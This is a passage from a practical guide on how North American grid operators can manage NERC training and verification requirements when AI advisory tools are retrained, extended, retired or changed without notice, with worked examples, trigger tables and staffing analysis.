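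The company in the example could adopt the new entries on February 1, verify its operators during February, and let only those who pass use the tool from March 1. It should adopt the entries before it verifies anyone, so that nobody can argue that the operators passed an earlier version of the task. An operator who was on leave in February can work without an advisory tool until someone verifies him. If the tool is a voltage controller that serves the whole network, he can't work without it, so he would need a verified colleague on the same shift.

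### What counts as a modified task

In the draft audit worksheet, NERC tells auditors that "simply rewording for clarification" doesn't count as modifying a task if the task's performance and knowledge requirements stay the same. AESO uses almost the same sentence in its 2026 worksheet, so the test is still in use, at least in Alberta. A company in the United States should check the test against NERC's current worksheet before relying on it.

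The sentence covers new wording for the same work. A new tool version often changes the work while the old wording still fits. But Part 3.1 refers to a modified task, so the company can ask the same two questions about the work itself: whether operators now have to do anything differently and whether they need to know anything new.

**A new screen** usually doesn't change the task. If the vendor changes the colors or moves a menu, operators need only a short notice. But a new layout might move the plants' current limits to a second display. If the entry on confirming the tool's inputs allows one minute, and operators who used to finish in 50 seconds now take 80, they must learn a faster way to do it. The task has then changed, even though the written action and standard are the same. The company can check for this by timing three or four operators on the new screen before it goes live.

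**A retrained model** is the hardest case because everything the operator sees may look the same. Suppose the company runs the old and new versions on 500 saved cases. The old version gets ten wrong and the new one gets six wrong, so the vendor can fairly report an improvement from 98 to 98.8 percent. But on the 20 cases that are winter evenings with several lines out, the old version gets none wrong and the new one gets four wrong. Operators who have learned to trust the tool on such evenings now need to know that it is wrong in one of every five of these cases, so the knowledge requirement has changed.

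If the new version's six errors were all among the old version's ten, operators would have no new weakness to learn about, and the company could record the task as unmodified. But it should be careful with small groups of cases, because a tool that is wrong on 14 percent of winter evenings would still get 20 out of 20 right about one time in 20.

**A wider operating range** can reverse the correct answer to an existing task. Suppose the vendor extends the redispatch tool's documented range from 13,000 to 14,500 MW of load and from two major lines out to three. An operator who says that the tool is outside its range at 13,800 MW would have been right before the change but is now wrong. Operators will also have to do more than look up a different number. With three lines out, they used to find a redispatch by hand, but now they will check the tool's recommendations. They need practice at that,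 so the company should treat the task as modified.

**When a tool goes from advising to acting**, some tasks change and new ones are added. If the redispatch tool starts sending instructions to plants without approval, the company has to repeat its decision procedure for the entry. It should do the same if the vendor withdraws the feature, because operators would have to take back a task that some of them may never have done.

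A strict approach to retraining can require many verifications. If a vendor retrains the model every month and each new version modifies the same entry, a company with 30 operators has 360 verifications a year. By the time the January version's six months run out, the vendor has replaced it several times. The company could instead collect the vendor's changes and install them twice a year, which would require 60 verifications a year. It would still install an urgent fix at once and warn each shift about it.

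### Retiring an entry

Part 3.1 covers additions and modifications but not deletions. In the first version of the standard, which had the same gap, NERC required companies to update their lists every year "to identify new or modified tasks for inclusion in training". Omitting deletions makes some sense in a training standard, since nobody needs training in a task that no longer exists. But it also means a company can delete an entry without showing that its operators can manage without it.

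An auditor may still notice a missing entry. In its draft worksheet, NERC has auditors request the company's previous task list, which they can compare with the current one to find additions. The same comparison would show what is missing, although auditors are instructed to sample only what the company added or changed.

Deleting a task can also modify the tasks that remain. When a company retires manual load forecasting, for example, its operators call for extra generation based on a forecast they did not make, so they need to know how to judge it. That modification has a deadline, even though the deletion does not.

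For each entry it retires, the company should keep a record with:

- the full wording of the entry, the date it came off the list and the person who approved this
- the reason, including what does the work now and what does it if that fails
- the result of a simulator exercise with the tool switched off
- the entries that now cover any skill or result that the grid still needs
- the old lesson, exercise and check sheet, and the date each operator last passed
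- the events that would bring the entry back, such as the loss of the backup program

NERC requires companies to keep their evidence of compliance for three years or since the last audit, whichever is longer. That is too short for this record. Suppose the company retires manual forecasting in 2027 and the vendor of its backup program goes out of business in 2032. Under the standard, restoring manual forecasting to the list counts as an addition, and the company has six months to verify its operators. But the operators may need the manual method that same week, and if the old lesson is gone, the trainers would have to reconstruct it from memory.

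### Changes without a change request

Control rooms already have a process for software changes under NERC's cybersecurity standards. CIP-010 covers configuration changes to a company's more important computer systems. Under CIP-010-4, the version in force in the mid-2020s, the company records a baseline for each system: its operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. It must then authorize and document any change that departs from the baseline. A company should check the version now in force.

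If the vendor replaces the file that holds a model's trained values but doesn't change the program's version number, every item in the baseline could stay the same. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns about this. It also warns that software which a utility cleared long ago can gain extra features from its vendor, and that employees can link an approved tool to another source of data. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such problems and reports no cases from control rooms, but the gap follows from what the baseline contains.

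A company that records the model file as a separate item with its own version would see when the file is replaced. That doesn't help if the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the company has no file to check.

The training department would also learn little from a change request, because CIP-010 is meant to protect systems from tampering and security weaknesses. A security reviewer can correctly approve a retrained model that comes from the real vendor and opens no new ports, without checking whether it performs worse than before on winter evenings.

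According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a FERC staff report of October 13, 2026 found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the cybersecurity standards cover. The report found that companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information. The finding comes from non-public audits of several companies and concerns access under another standard, CIP-004. It is evidence that companies are adopting AI tools, but not that anyone is checking how updates affect operators.

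A tool can also become less reliable when nobody has changed it. If a large data center connects to the network, the power flows on an ordinary afternoon may no longer resemble anything in the model's training data. No software change process would detect this, because the tool's file, version and settings are still the same.

### Sending tool changes to the training department

The company therefore needs its own triggers, meaning events that require someone to notify the training department. The triggers below are suggestions and do not come from a standard.

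| Event | Who is likely to know first | What the trainers should ask |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new training data | Vendor or data scientist | Is the tool now wrong in conditions where it used to be right? |
| Data source added, lost or replaced | EMS support staff | Do operators have to check different inputs? |
| Documented range widened or narrowed | Vendor | In which conditions does the correct response change? |
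| Tool gains permission to send commands, or loses an approval step | Cybersecurity staff | Who acts now, and who can stop the tool? |
| Display, alarm or off switch changed | Operators | Can operators still meet the time limits in their tasks? |
| Backup program changed or removed | EMS support staff | Does a retired manual method have to come back? |
| New plant, line or large load on the grid | Planning engineers | Are common conditions now outside the tool's range? |
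| Different answers to saved cases | Whoever runs the weekly test | What changed, and when? |

The saved cases are meant to detect changes that nobody announces. For example, the company stores 50 past situations with the tool's answers and reruns them every week. If an answer changes although the company has installed nothing, someone has changed the model or its settings. A tool built on a language model may word its answers slightly differently each time, so the company has to compare the recommended actions instead of the exact words. The test can miss a change that affects none of the 50 cases. It also can't detect a change in the grid, because the cases are old.

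The company can write most of the other triggers into documents that people already use. It can add a line to the software change form asking whether the change affects what operators do or need to know. It can also use the vendor contract to require 60 days' notice of new model versions and the right to keep the old version until the company is ready to switch. If a new version goes live on March 1, the vendor must announce it by December 31, which leaves January to write the entries and February to verify the operators.

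A trainer and an experienced operator can then decide together whether each change modifies a task. They should record the date, the version and their reason even when they decide it does not, because the draft worksheet has a question about which tasks the company modified and when. If five tools each change monthly, they will make 60 decisions a year. At ten minutes per decision, each person will spend ten hours a year on this. That is little effort compared with verifying 30 operators on a task that has not changed, or with the consequences of failing to verify them on one that has.

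### Whether the people who maintain the model need training

This arrangement depends on the person who retrains the model knowing that operators have tasks built around it. Requirement R5 makes companies teach this to Operations Support Personnel, but that term is defined narrowly. It covers only people who, in direct support of Real-time operations, perform outage coordination or assessments for the current or next day, or who determine operating limits or operating nomograms (charts of the combinations of conditions in which the grid can run safely).

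| Person | Under R5? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who reviews tomorrow's outages with an AI tool | Yes | Performs a next-day assessment |
| Engineer who uses a learned model to set a line's limit | Yes | Determines a System Operating Limit |
| Data scientist who retrains the redispatch model | No | Neither assesses outages nor determines limits |
| IT specialist who installs the new version | No | Same |
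| Analyst who prepares only seasonal assessments | No | NERC's drafting team excluded seasonal assessments |
| Data scientist who retrains a model that calculates limits | Unclear | Depends on who determines the limit |

In the unclear case, an engineer may review each limit the model calculates before it reaches the control room. The engineer then determines the limit, and the data scientist only supplies a tool. If the limits go straight to the control room, the data scientist's choices set them, and a company would have trouble naming anyone else who determines them.

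The definition is better read as excluding the data scientist who maintains the outage-review tool, because it covers only individuals who "perform" the outage assessment. NERC's drafting team explained that activities supporting a current-day or next-day assessment may take place ahead of time. Maintaining the tool could count as such an activity, but the team was explaining when the work can happen, not whom the definition covers.

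NERC excluded people who maintain software partly because, in its count of grid events, it had attributed very few to their training. In comments that NERC (2014) collected on a late draft, one commenter cited an earlier count, in which two of 263 events were a training issue, and argued that the same kind of analysis would also exclude Operations Support Personnel. But NERC did not distinguish the two groups on event data alone. FERC had required training for operations planning and support staff, but had only asked NERC to consider it for EMS staff.

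A company can train its model maintainers anyway, and can do so outside its R5 program so that it doesn't have to produce evidence on them at every audit. It should still write down how it decided who falls under R5, because AESO has auditors review how companies identify these people and warns that an undocumented method may count against the company.

The training can be short. In an hour, a data scientist can watch an operator check a recommendation on the simulator and see which of the tool's behaviors the operator relies on. She can then go through the list entries that mention the tool and learn whom to call before she changes it. If her next version does better on average but worse on winter evenings, she will know that the decline matters to the control room.
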